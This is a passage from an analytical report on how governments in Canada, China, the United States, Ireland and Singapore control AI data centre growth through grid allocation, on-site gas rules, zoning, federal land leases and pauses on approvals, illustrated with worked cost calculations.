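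Two projects received almost all of the grid capacity that Alberta allocated to data centres. The Greenlight Electricity Centre, a joint project of the pipeline company Pembina and the developer Kineticor, got 907 MW, and TransAlta, a power producer, got 230 MW for a site beside its Keephills power station. Unlike British Columbia, Alberta didn't score applicants on jobs or foreign ownership. The grid operator, AESO, was protecting reliability and had no mandate to judge which data centre would be best for the province.

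The limit also applied only to power from the grid, and the provincial government encourages developers to supply their own. The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026) describes a planned complex near the town of Olds with 1.4 GW of gas-fired generation, more than AESO's whole allocation. A plant of that size needs approval from the Alberta Utilities Commission, so the developer would still need a provincial body's permission, though not AESO's.

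### China: hubs, energy reviews and discounts for domestic chips

China's government plans where much of the country's compute should go. In February 2022 it approved eight national computing hubs under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. Four serve the heavily populated regions around Beijing, Shanghai, the Pearl River Delta, and Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, which have more spare energy and cheaper land. The western hubs suit work that can tolerate a slight delay in sending data, such as storage and model training.

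China's energy rules reinforce the plan. Measures issued in 2023 by the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency, require an energy-conservation review before construction of any project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year. A data centre reaches that level with an average draw of less than 0.6 MW, so the review covers every site large enough to matter for AI. Officials check the project's efficiency and how its demand fits local energy targets. In the hubs, the planners set a maximum power usage effectiveness of 1.25 in the east and 1.2 in the west, compared with a target of 1.3 in Britain's Covenant.

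These controls affect where companies build and how efficiently, while power discounts have also influenced which chips they buy. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering to cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips. Sites using chips from Nvidia or other foreign makers did not qualify. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had complained that chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic makers were expensive to run. According to the newspaper, producing the same AI output took about 30 to 50% more electricity on these chips than on Nvidia's H20, which was designed to comply with American export limits.

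If a domestic chip uses 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work, a one-third discount makes their power bills equal. At 30% more, a discount of about 23% is enough. The full 50% discount therefore makes the domestic chip's bill 25 to 35% lower than the H20's. The advantage would be smaller or might disappear against a newer, more efficient Nvidia chip.

The Financial Times put the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or 5.6 US cents. If that is half the usual price, a 1 GW site running all year would save about $490 million a year, or roughly 2.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the site's computing hardware. A company that badly wanted Nvidia's chips could afford to give up the discount. The discount was probably more useful for making domestic chips tolerable to companies that Beijing was already pressing to buy fewer American ones.

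That makes it a clear case of governments using electricity subsidies, rather than refusals of power, to steer the choice of chips. The newspaper described local offers as of late 2025, and they may not still be in place a year later. Provinces can raise, cut or end such subsidies without changing national law.

### Bring your own generation

A government with no surplus electricity to allocate can adopt a bring-your-own-generation rule, which requires developers to build or pay for new power plants to match their demand. The plants can be on site or elsewhere on the grid. The generation must be new because a data centre that contracts with an existing nuclear plant takes power that other customers were using, so the region's shortage remains.

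A rule requiring data centres to match their electricity use with generation can count either the energy produced over a year or the power available when supply is tightest relative to demand. A 100 MW data centre uses up to 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, and a 400 MW solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would produce the same amount. On a winter evening, however, the farm would produce nothing while the data centre still drew 100 MW. A rule based on annual energy can reduce emissions without preventing a shortage at the peak, so a region worried about blackouts needs a rule based on the power available in its tightest hours.

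BloombergNEF finds that these rules can speed up grid access, but that their effect on the climate depends on the details. In much of the United States, a developer can meet them with a new gas plant. Ireland also asks for extra renewable energy.

There have been several attempts in PJM to make data centres fund new supply. The most direct was a plan to cut power to new large customers that brought no generation, which FERC rejected in October 2026. In January of that year, the White House and a group of governors had urged PJM to auction 15-year contracts for new power plants and charge the cost to data centres without their own supply. PJM needs FERC's approval to impose any new charge like this. Signatories of the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge include Microsoft.

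Pennsylvania is using state permits to influence data centres' electricity supply without relying on PJM. Utility Dive reports that an executive order signed by Governor Josh Shapiro on 18 August offers faster state permits to data centres above 25 MW that accept the state's standards. The standards require them to get their electricity from new generation in the same local zone of PJM's network and to pay all the grid costs they cause. A rising share of the power must also be firm and clean, starting at 10% in January 2027 and reaching 32% by 2035.

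If a developer signs, the state's environmental department will review its application when it comes in. Otherwise, the department won't consider the application until the developer holds every local permit and any authorisation it needs to take or discharge water. Suppose local permits take 18 months and the state review takes 12. A developer who signs can do both at once and finish in 18 months, while one who doesn't needs 30. A year's delay could easily cost a large campus more than the new power plant adds to its bills.

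The order controls electricity supply through an office that doesn't regulate electricity. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think it should end hopes of selling power from existing plants to new data centres in Pennsylvania, although Talen's existing contract to supply Amazon from a nuclear plant appears safe. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned against changing the rules for projects under way. Its concern has some basis, since Shapiro also told officials to remove existing data centre projects from an older fast-track programme. But developers don't have to sign, so the strength of the preference depends on how much they want to build in Pennsylvania.

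### On-site gas as a way round the grid

Developers mainly avoid all these allocation systems by building gas plants next to their data centres. BloombergNEF attributes this to grid delays and the very large profits from opening sooner. Renewables have played little part because they need more land and can't produce power on demand.

BloombergNEF estimates that the gas plants announced for American data centres would emit 345 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if developers built and ran them all. It also estimates that they would raise emissions by 10% of the American power sector's 2025 total. That increase is well below 345 million tonnes, presumably because BloombergNEF subtracts what the grid would have emitted to supply the same data centres.

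Gas plants typically emit 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so emissions of 345 million tonnes correspond to roughly 690 to 860 terawatt-hours a year, or about 80 to 100 GW running continuously. (The true figure is lower if BloombergNEF included leaks from gas wells and pipelines.) That output would be around a third of the 2,354 terawatt-hours BloombergNEF expects all the world's data centres to use in 2035. Developers are very unlikely to build everything they have announced, because that share is so large for one fuel in one country.

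A plant cut off from the grid also has to provide its own reserves. If a 1 GW campus had 20 turbines of 50 MW each, and each turbine was independently out of service 5% of the time, all 20 would be working only 36% of the time. With 25 turbines, at least 20 would be working about 99.9% of the time, but the developer would have to buy a quarter more turbines. A grid connection spreads this reserve across many customers, which is one reason developers often treat on-site gas as a temporary supply until the connection is ready. BloombergNEF warns that once a plant exists, running it may stay profitable long after the campus can connect to the grid.

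On-site generation still requires several permissions in the United States, plus equipment that no government allocates:

| What the developer needs | Who decides | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency, under federal law | Emission limits and local air quality |
| New interstate gas pipeline | FERC | Whether the public interest requires it |
| New pipeline within one state | State authorities | Route, safety and, in some states, need |
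| Consent to build the power plant | State siting board or local government | Land use, environment and sometimes need |
| Right to buy from a plant someone else owns | State utility law | Whether the local utility has a monopoly on sales |
| Turbines | Manufacturer | Price and place in the order book |

Some states grant air permits readily. TheEnergyMag reports that Texas approved one for Pacifico Energy's planned 7.65 GW campus, more than six times the power of the Abilene site, and that Pennsylvania approved 15 gas generators to back up an AI data centre in Clearfield. An air permit allows a plant to emit pollution, but the developer must still obtain gas and turbines, and the wait for large turbines may delay such a project much longer than any official decision.

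Developers can also try to avoid the permit. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without a permit for months to power one of the world's largest AI sites. It argued that temporary turbines were exempt. The county health department, which had authority over the site's power supply, issued a permit for 15 of the turbines in July 2025, after environmental and civil rights groups had objected.

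Generating power from gas on site moves the state's control to other agencies and usually narrows it. An air-quality agency can demand cleaner turbines or limit how many hours they run. Unlike British Columbia and the British government, it has no authority to prefer a Canadian owner, require the project to provide computing for public bodies, or compare the project with a factory that wants the same power. It also doesn't normally choose between applicants, except where local air is so polluted that one plant's emissions leave no room for another's. FERC gains some power when a developer chooses gas, because it can refuse an interstate pipeline but generally can't refuse a grid connection.

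How much control a government loses when developers find an alternative to grid power depends on who regulates that alternative. In Texas, a developer with gas nearby can avoid the queue for grid power and face mainly technical conditions. In British Columbia, new power plants of 50 MW or more need an environmental assessment certificate from provincial ministers. A developer who lost the competition for hydroelectric power and planned a large gas plant instead would still need the same government's approval.

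## Land: zoning, public sites and local refusal

A developer who avoids the grid by building a gas plant still needs land for both the plant and the data centre. Governments control land by regulating what private owners may build and by owning land themselves. As landlords, they can choose a tenant, bargain over terms or leave the site empty. In the United States, counties, cities and townships do most of the regulating. The federal government owns more than a quarter of the country's land, and since 2025 it has offered some of it for AI data centres.

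### How a county approves a data centre

A county's zoning ordinance divides its land into districts, such as agricultural, residential and industrial, and lists what owners may build in each. If the list includes data centres "by right", county staff check the plans against fixed standards for height, noise and distance from neighbours, and nobody votes. If it includes them as a special use, the developer needs a special-use permit, which the county grants case by case. If the list leaves them out, the developer must ask the county to rezone the land.

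Suppose a developer holds an option on 600 acres of farmland in a county that allows data centres only in industrial districts, and only as a special use. It needs both a rezoning and a permit. Details vary by state, but the project can usually fail at any of these steps:

| Step | Who decides | How the project can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Rezoning | Elected county board, advised by an appointed planning commission | The board votes no, or delays until the option on the land runs out |
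| Special-use permit | The county board or a zoning appeals board | The project fails a test in the ordinance, or a condition such as a noise limit makes it too expensive |
| Public hearings | Nobody, but the county must hold them | Opponents win over board members, or find a mistake in the public notice |
| Referendum (some states) | Local voters | Residents collect enough signatures, and voters overturn the rezoning |
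| Site plan and building permits | County staff | Drainage, roads or fire safety fall short |
| Appeal | A court | A judge annuls the approval, for example because of that faulty notice |

A refusal to rezone is the hardest kind to challenge in court. Rezoning changes local law, so courts usually uphold the local board's decision unless it was arbitrary. A board that refuses a special-use permit generally has to cite a standard in the ordinance and evidence from the hearing. Where data centres are allowed by right, officials have very little discretion, which makes land already zoned for them valuable. But a county can end by-right approval, as Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, did in March 2025. New projects there need a vote of the elected board.

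A county can also adopt a moratorium, which pauses approvals of new projects for a set period, usually while the county writes stricter rules. Developers who already hold permits and have spent money on construction can normally continue, because most states protect such "vested rights". As with AEP Ohio's older electricity contracts, the new restrictions mostly affect later applicants.

### The federal government as landlord

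In January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14141 required the Energy and Defense Departments each to find at least three sites and lease them competitively to AI developers. Tenants would pay all costs, add new clean power to match their demand and accept security terms for their AI work. In July 2025, President Trump replaced it with Executive Order 14318, which dropped the clean-energy rules and streamlined environmental reviews, according to RCR Wireless' *US DoE selects four federal sites for AI DC projects*. The new order also required the Defense Department to lease suitable land on military bases. That October, the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases.

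In July 2025, the day after Trump signed his order, the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. They came from a list of 16, according to Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants*. Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio, was on the list but not chosen. It is now the most advanced of the federal projects.

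| Site | Developer | Planned data centre | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | 10 GW, mostly on private land nearby | 189 acres leased in February 2026 |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Developers selected in July 2026, completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease negotiations since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | None | Department turned down all proposals for now |
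| Idaho | None announced | None | Bids closed in November 2025 |

The law firm Perkins Coie reported that the department expected to announce its choice for Idaho, where it had offered 44,000 acres, by 19 December 2025, but it doesn't appear to have done so. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that a department spokesman said it would concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah instead of Oak Ridge, and gave no other reason. Both counties around Oak Ridge were adopting two-year moratoria at about that time, but these don't apply inside the city of Oak Ridge, so they may not have influenced the decision.

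The Savannah River site belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons. Its *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) shows that Amentum, an engineering contractor, has won the right to negotiate a lease but does not yet have one. The plan includes about 2 GW of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power.

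Tenants pay nearly all the costs. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* reports that applicants must fund, build, operate and decommission their projects, and arrange grid connections for any new power plants. A landlord can also screen tenants by nationality much more easily than a zoning board can. The terms for Oak Ridge excluded "entities of concern", a category aimed at companies tied to rival governments, and required bidders to disclose foreign connections.

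SB Energy made further commitments at Portsmouth as part of a wider deal with the government and AEP Ohio. According to the Department of Energy (2026), the company will pay for faster cleanup of the site and for $4.2 billion of transmission lines. It will also pay for the power plants and lines built to serve it, whether or not it uses the electricity, and will cut its demand or supply backup power in emergencies.

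### How much of Portsmouth is federal

SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, plans 17 data centre buildings at Portsmouth. Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*, reports that OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, cites a figure of 8,024 MW for the computing equipment alone, from SB Energy's stock market filing. That is an average of 472 MW per building, more than half the figure for all the computing equipment on the Abilene campus.

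Very little of the project will stand on government land. In a request for help with federal permits, SB Energy described a complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the federal site. The 189 acres of leased federal land make up less than 7% of the combined area. Baxtel's *SB Energy*, an entry in an industry directory, places the first building on the leased land, and the company expects to put most of the other buildings elsewhere. The federal lease helped launch the project, but the company mainly needed farmland whose owners were willing to sell.

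Construction has barely started, if at all. Officials held a groundbreaking ceremony in March 2026, but the Department of Energy's *CX-270956* (2026), dated 29 April, still concerned an environmental assessment of the leased ground. Salley found an approved construction stormwater permit, but no evidence in state records from September and October that full-scale building was under way. In October SB Energy said that clearing and grading would begin within weeks. The earliest date for Portsmouth is 2028, though under Biden's order data centres on federal land were meant to be fully running by the end of 2027.

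### What a federal site spares a developer

Former nuclear sites have large plots, roads, water and the heavy power lines that uranium enrichment required. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* says that a developer would otherwise spend years building much of this, and that the federal government, as landlord, is willing to speed up permits. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, but it's less clear how far a private tenant shares that immunity.

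A developer doesn't need a federal lease to get faster federal permits. In June the Permitting Council, an agency that coordinates federal reviews, gave the Portsmouth project a managed timetable with public deadlines. The council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes it as the first computing project to receive one. SB Energy had asked for help with the Army Corps of Engineers permit it needs to fill some streams and wetlands on the private land, and told the council that it wasn't seeking help with any Energy Department permits. A large data centre that needed a similar permit could apply for the same timetable without using any federal land.

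OpenAI expects the existing grid at Portsmouth to supply most of the power for the first 800 MW in 2028, which is 8% of the planned 10 GW. The rest depends on new gas plants and transmission lines. Salley lists applications for a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW and a proposal for a 33-mile pipeline, so the state's environmental agency and other authorities still have a say. At Paducah, the state utility commission must approve the power supply contract, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

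A lease does not include chips either. The buildings at Portsmouth could run about 3.9 million Blackwell GPUs, though by 2028 they will probably contain fewer, newer ones. OpenAI's access to them depends on Nvidia, which will supply the computing systems, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and guarantee part of the rent on the first nine buildings. This commercial arrangement probably matters more to OpenAI than who owns the land.

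One drawback of federal land is that some of it is contaminated. Paducah and Savannah River are both in Superfund, the federal programme for the country's most contaminated places, according to Fierce Network's *DOE greenlights $100B plan to turn Superfund site into data center*. The cleanup at Paducah is expected to end in 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

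A later government may also want its land back. Since March 2026 the Interior Department has paid offshore wind developers billions of dollars to give up federal leases, and Latitude Media argues that a future administration could do the same to data centres if the courts allow it. *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* (Lavelle, 2026) reports that critics of the new permitting Act fear the opposite, that it will lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land. Such a lock-in would benefit tenants with 20-year projects.

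### Opposition close to home

In October 2026, 71% of Americans told the news site Heatmap that they would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) also reports fights over projects in hundreds of towns. The question was about a nearby data centre, so some of those people may accept one elsewhere, but every site has neighbours, and county boards answer to them.

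Counts of the projects opponents have stopped are less reliable. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 20 American projects, together worth $98 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. That total is old, relies on developers' announced values and mixes delays with refusals. It would also include any project that later moved to another county and went ahead.

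On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC. Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026) reports that data centres lost 40 of them.

Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) tracks several kinds of measure, so the 40 were not all bans. Besides outright bans, it includes caps on megawatts, referendums on a particular rezoning, rules requiring voters to approve future projects, and advisory questions with no legal force. The places were not a random sample either, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry about a project. Even so, 40 out of 41 is a remarkable result for an industry that promises jobs and tax revenue, and developers will surely consider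 it when they choose sites.

Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, says voters were worried about electricity costs and wanted local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also cites concern about pollution and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought these projects for years before the issue reached so many ballots. Tax breaks are another grievance. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that Texas' sales tax exemption for data centres will cost about $3.3 billion, and quotes an El Paso organiser who says rural counties resent the exemption while their schools are closing.

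### Consent or veto

The case for local control is that neighbours live with the noise, traffic and loss of farmland, while most of the profits and nearly all the users are elsewhere. Data centres also create few permanent jobs for the money invested. Paducah's developers expect to invest more than $100 billion and create about 600 permanent jobs, or about one for every $167 million. A vote before construction is also residents' best chance to stop a project, because vested rights protect the developer afterwards.

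The consent argument is weaker for electricity bills. If an Ohio township turns down a data centre and the developer builds it 50 miles away, the same regional grid has to supply it. The township's residents avoid the noise but may still pay much the same share of the grid upgrades. For protection from higher rates, they need the state utility commission or FERC.

The opposing argument is that a county board has no reason to consider national needs. Energy Secretary Wright presents data centres on federal land as a way to win an AI race with China. If he is right that the whole country benefits, each county could sensibly refuse a project it would welcome in the next county, and too few data centres would get built.

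How serious this is depends on how many alternatives a developer has. Suppose three counties have suitable sites and each would approve the project with a probability of 70%. The chance that at least one says yes is 97%. If local opposition cuts each county's probability to 30%, the chance falls to 66%. With ten suitable counties, it would still be 97%. A developer who can build almost anywhere therefore loses little from local vetoes, while one who needs a rare site with spare grid capacity could lose a lot. (The calculation assumes that counties decide independently, which is less realistic when opinion is shifting nationwide.)

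The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so it is too early to say that refusals in a few places are blocking national capacity. OpenAI, for example, has found a site for 8 GW in a rural county of about 27,000 people. But local refusals can push projects towards communities too poor or too badly organised to resist, where developers may get permits without much real consent.

Compensation could settle some of these disputes. A draft agreement that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November would exempt each Portsmouth building from property tax for 15 years in exchange for fixed payments. If SB Energy builds all 17 buildings, the local authorities would receive $1.5 billion, including $120 million that the company would owe by September 2029 even if no building were operating. Not all of this would be a gain for the authorities, because the payments replace taxes. The total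 is about 0.5% of the roughly $300 billion that a 10 GW campus would cost at Epoch AI's rate per gigawatt, which suggests that the company could afford to offer much more.

Money won't persuade everyone, and payments to a county or its schools may do little for the family living next to the turbines. A state could instead take the decision away from local governments, as some already do for large power stations. Britain is moving in that direction with its national policy for large data centres and, to a lesser extent, its AI Growth Zones. After November's elections, few American state politicians will be eager to try it. Ruddock notes that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a statewide moratorium.

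## Pauses on approvals in Texas, Ireland and Singapore

Texas had already tried a narrower pause than the one Hinojosa promised. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told officials to stop connecting large data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited the projects waiting for power. Ireland and Singapore had paused approvals several years earlier, and for much longer.

A pause on approvals favours developers who already have approval, because they keep it and face fewer new competitors. Other developers have to wait, and often find different terms when approvals resume.

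### Texas before the pause

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), a nonprofit company, runs the grid that serves most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees it. In 2025 the legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which sets rules for new customers of 75 MW or more, enough for about 30,000 Blackwell GPUs. To request a connection, they must pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show that they control the site, and disclose any similar request elsewhere that might lead them to drop this one. When the grid is close to running short, ERCOT can tell them to cut their demand or switch to backup generators, and in the worst emergencies it can have them disconnected.

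The law also restricts developers who want to attach a data centre to an existing power station. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation to state legislators by ERCOT's chief executive, explains that such a deal must not stop ERCOT from using the plant to serve everyone else in an emergency. The restriction covers only plants that existed before 1 September 2025, which gives developers a reason to build new ones.

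ERCOT (2026) also requires financial security of $50,000 per MW, which is less than the deposits in the earlier example of a developer with five possible sites. If that developer forfeited this sum at each site where it withdrew, a fourth application would still be barely worth filing.

Developers asked for far more power than Texas has ever used. ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026) lists more than 438 GW of requests in mid-2026, nearly 90% of them from data centres. Webb's *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (2026) puts the total at 474 GW by early August. ERCOT's record peak demand, set in August 2023, is 85.5 GW.

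In June 2026 the commission approved a plan to study these requests in batches, beginning with a one-off transitional group called Batch Zero. A project could enter only if it had already been through certain studies and had supplied a technical model of how its equipment would behave on the grid. The most advanced projects count as "base load", meaning that the study takes their demand as given. Others compete for the remaining capacity, and ERCOT tells each one how many megawatts it can have in every year from 2028 to 2032. Vegas gives a preliminary count from 28 July:

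| Category | Projects | Proposed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for a yearly allocation | 127 | 114 GW |
| Excluded, no technical model | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |

(The categories add up to 498 GW, somewhat more than the total Webb reported a week later.)

Before Abbott intervened, ERCOT's entry rules had already excluded almost 60% of the proposed demand. Demand from the eligible projects was still more than twice the record peak. Webb reports that officials considered 65 GW the most likely to be built by 2032.

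### What Abbott halted

On 3 August Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT in a letter to audit the data centres seeking connections before letting any more proceed. He didn't need a new law, because the governor appoints the commissioners and the commission oversees ERCOT. Both complied. The same day, ERCOT announced in its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) that it would not classify the Batch Zero projects by 7 August as planned. ERCOT needed the commission's formal consent to miss deadlines in ERCOT's own planning rules, and applied for it a week later.

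Abbott had been courting the industry less than a year earlier, and he reversed course during a difficult election campaign. A Fox News poll in late July put him one percentage point ahead of Hinojosa. She said his pause "could be for one day" and called for a moratorium until the legislature met.

The halt applied only to some data centres. ERCOT (2026) told the commission on 20 August that it had stopped approving the energisation, or switching on, of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. Factories and other large customers could still connect, as could data centres between 25 and 75 MW. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data centres in that range, including cryptocurrency mines, with a combined demand of about 8.8 GW. The order also didn't affect sites that were already running, or campuses that would never use ERCOT's grid. KUT's *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data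 center approvals* (2026) estimates that about 300 large data centres could face delays.

The halt was hardest on projects that had almost finished ERCOT's process. Seventeen large data centres and cryptocurrency mines that expected to connect by the end of 2026 had completed every other step. Together they planned to reach a peak demand of 6.6 GW over five years.

BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, or 1% of what a gigawatt costs to build and equip at Epoch AI's estimate. Losses would vary widely between projects. A developer whose power isn't due until 2029 may lose nothing from a pause of a few months. But if a finished 1 GW campus contained $20 billion of computing hardware with a useful life of five years,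 the hardware would lose about $330 million in value every month it stood idle. Few of the 17 sites are likely to have been in that position, since most large campuses start with a fraction of their final demand and an owner may be able to install the chips elsewhere.

To limit knock-on delays, ERCOT asked the commission to let it provisionally include projects in its quarterly stability studies. A large customer can't connect until it has been through one of these studies, and only projects with a final classification could enter them. Without the change, six projects totalling 2 GW would have missed the August study and their chance of connecting in early 2027. Up to 17 more, totalling 6.9 GW, could have missed the next study.

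### Closing the on-site gas route

The August order stopped developers from connecting to ERCOT's grid, but they could still build a gas plant on site. On 21 September Abbott blocked that option by extending the pause to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits. TCEQ also handles permits for stormwater runoff from construction sites, so the new order could stop developers from breaking ground.

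Cobler (2026) reports in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* that Abbott wanted TCEQ to wait for two audits, one by ERCOT and one by the Texas Water Development Board, and to consider the information from them in its permit decisions. Data centre companies would have to report their electricity and water use, tax breaks, ownership and effects on local communities.

In October the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance noticed that some construction permits for data centres were still going through despite the order. TCEQ suspended those permits, then shut down its entire automated filing system and made applicants send paper forms to its staff, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), reprinted from The Texas Tribune.

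Abbott lost the election on 3 November. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on the effects on communities, and TCEQ resumed its normal reviews. Public Citizen objected that TCEQ had done so without sharing the results or explaining how it would use them. The objection seems fair, because Abbott had justified the pause by saying TCEQ needed the audit's findings, and ERCOT had not yet published them.

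### The state of the audit in December

ERCOT is running two separate reviews, and only one of them can remove a project. The eligibility review checks whether each Batch Zero project meets the entry rules. Depending on its category, a developer may have to show that it:

- controls the site and has any discretionary approvals it needs
- has ordered equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more
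- has binding contracts with builders and a confirmed end user
- has provided the financial security.

ERCOT may inspect certain sites that are due to connect before April 2027. Developers can explain any inconsistency, but ERCOT will disqualify a project if it fails or its developer doesn't respond.

The community review covers the water, tax and neighbourhood questions, and it includes data centres of 25 to 75 MW. By 5 November ERCOT had replies from 93% of 465 projects. The review only collects information and sets no standard that projects must meet. A wasteful data centre can therefore keep its place if it has a customer and a signed building contract, while an efficient one may lose its place if it is still looking for a customer.

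ERCOT is due to file both reports on 10 December, and the commission will discuss them on 17 December. Under the plan ERCOT presented in August, large data centres can't switch on until the eligibility review is complete, so restarting environmental permits in November didn't by itself allow them to do so.

ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals before Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements. Developers also caused some of the delay. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of their technical models and found only about 18% acceptable at the first attempt.

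The pause has still delayed parts of the process. ERCOT said in August that it did not yet know how the pause would affect its 9 April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study results. Its long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment could also be late, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). ERCOT expects to take applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027. Projects that missed the July deadlines for Batch Zero will generally have to apply then, so a short pause still leaves the 326 eligible projects well ahead of later applicants.

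The pause also gave companies a reason to volunteer for stricter terms. *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that developers including Skybox Datacenters and Mara committed to the standards Abbott wanted within a week of his letter. In June he had told regulators to make data centres pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure built for them. Abbott is about to leave office, so the developers' promises to him may not be worth much, but Hinojosa has no obvious reason to ask for less and has said she would keep approvals paused until legislators pass new laws.

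A separate dispute over transmission lines could affect Texas for longer than the audit. Just before the pause, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and state senator Charles Schwertner urged the commission to reject applications for $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines, which could serve oil and gas producers as well as data centres. If the commission rejected them, ERCOT would have less capacity to share out in every future batch.

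### Ireland: a halt without a formal ban

In 2021 data centres in Ireland had contracts for roughly 1,800 MW of grid capacity, including sites already running, and developers had applied for about 2,000 MW more. The country's peak demand was then around 5,000 MW. Much of the new demand was around Dublin, where the network was already under strain.

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), considered a moratorium but decided against it. In November 2021 it told the grid operators to assess each application by its location, whether the data centre could bring enough generation or storage to cover its own demand, and whether it could cut consumption when asked. EirGrid, which operates the high-voltage network, then said it was unlikely to offer new connections in the Dublin area before 2028. This was close to a ban for developers without a contract. Because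 EirGrid was applying criteria rather than a formal ban, there was no deadline for deciding whether to lift the restriction.

Irish data centres with existing connection agreements kept them and could increase their electricity use up to the capacity they had reserved. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centres used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024. Their consumption rose throughout the halt, but more slowly each year, by 31% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

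Planning consent was another obstacle. In August 2024 South Dublin County Council refused Google permission for a new data centre, citing insufficient grid capacity and a lack of on-site renewable power, even though a council can't allocate grid capacity itself.

In December 2025 the CRU adopted a new connection policy to replace the halt. A new data centre must provide generation or storage that can deliver power on demand, with capacity equal to the full connection it requests. The generation or storage can be on site or nearby, and must take part in the wholesale electricity market. The data centre must also match 80% of its annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland, but it has several years after connecting to do so.

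In Ireland, a 100 MW data centre that runs at full power all year needs 100 MW of batteries, gas engines or similar plant to cover the hours when electricity supply is tightest. It also needs about 700,000 megawatt-hours a year of new renewable electricity, which would take roughly 270 MW of wind turbines running at an average of 30% of their maximum output.

These terms favour companies that can finance a power plant along with a data centre. They also make the goals of the climate policy behind them harder to meet, because gas is often the easiest way to provide dispatchable power for long periods. If the plants run only when the grid is short of power, their emissions will be modest, but a data centre that relies on them every day could emit far more than the renewable percentage suggests.

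### Singapore: from a land freeze to competitions

Singapore's government owns most of the country's land, so it could stop new data centres by declining to make sites available. From 2019 it paused the release of state land for data centres and the development of new ones on state land it had already leased. Its main concerns were their use of land and electricity and their carbon emissions. Data centres used about 7% of Singapore's electricity in 2020, when nearly all of the country's electricity came from natural gas.

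Existing data centres in Singapore kept running, and approved projects went ahead, including a 150 MW data centre that Facebook had announced in 2018. A rival that arrived two years later had to rent space from a company already there or build in another country.

The government ended the pause in 2022 but didn't return to ordinary applications. Its economic development and digital agencies now hold competitions for set amounts of capacity:

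| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Capacity | 60 MW planned, about 80 MW awarded | At least 200 MW |
| Maximum power usage effectiveness | 1.3 | 1.25 |
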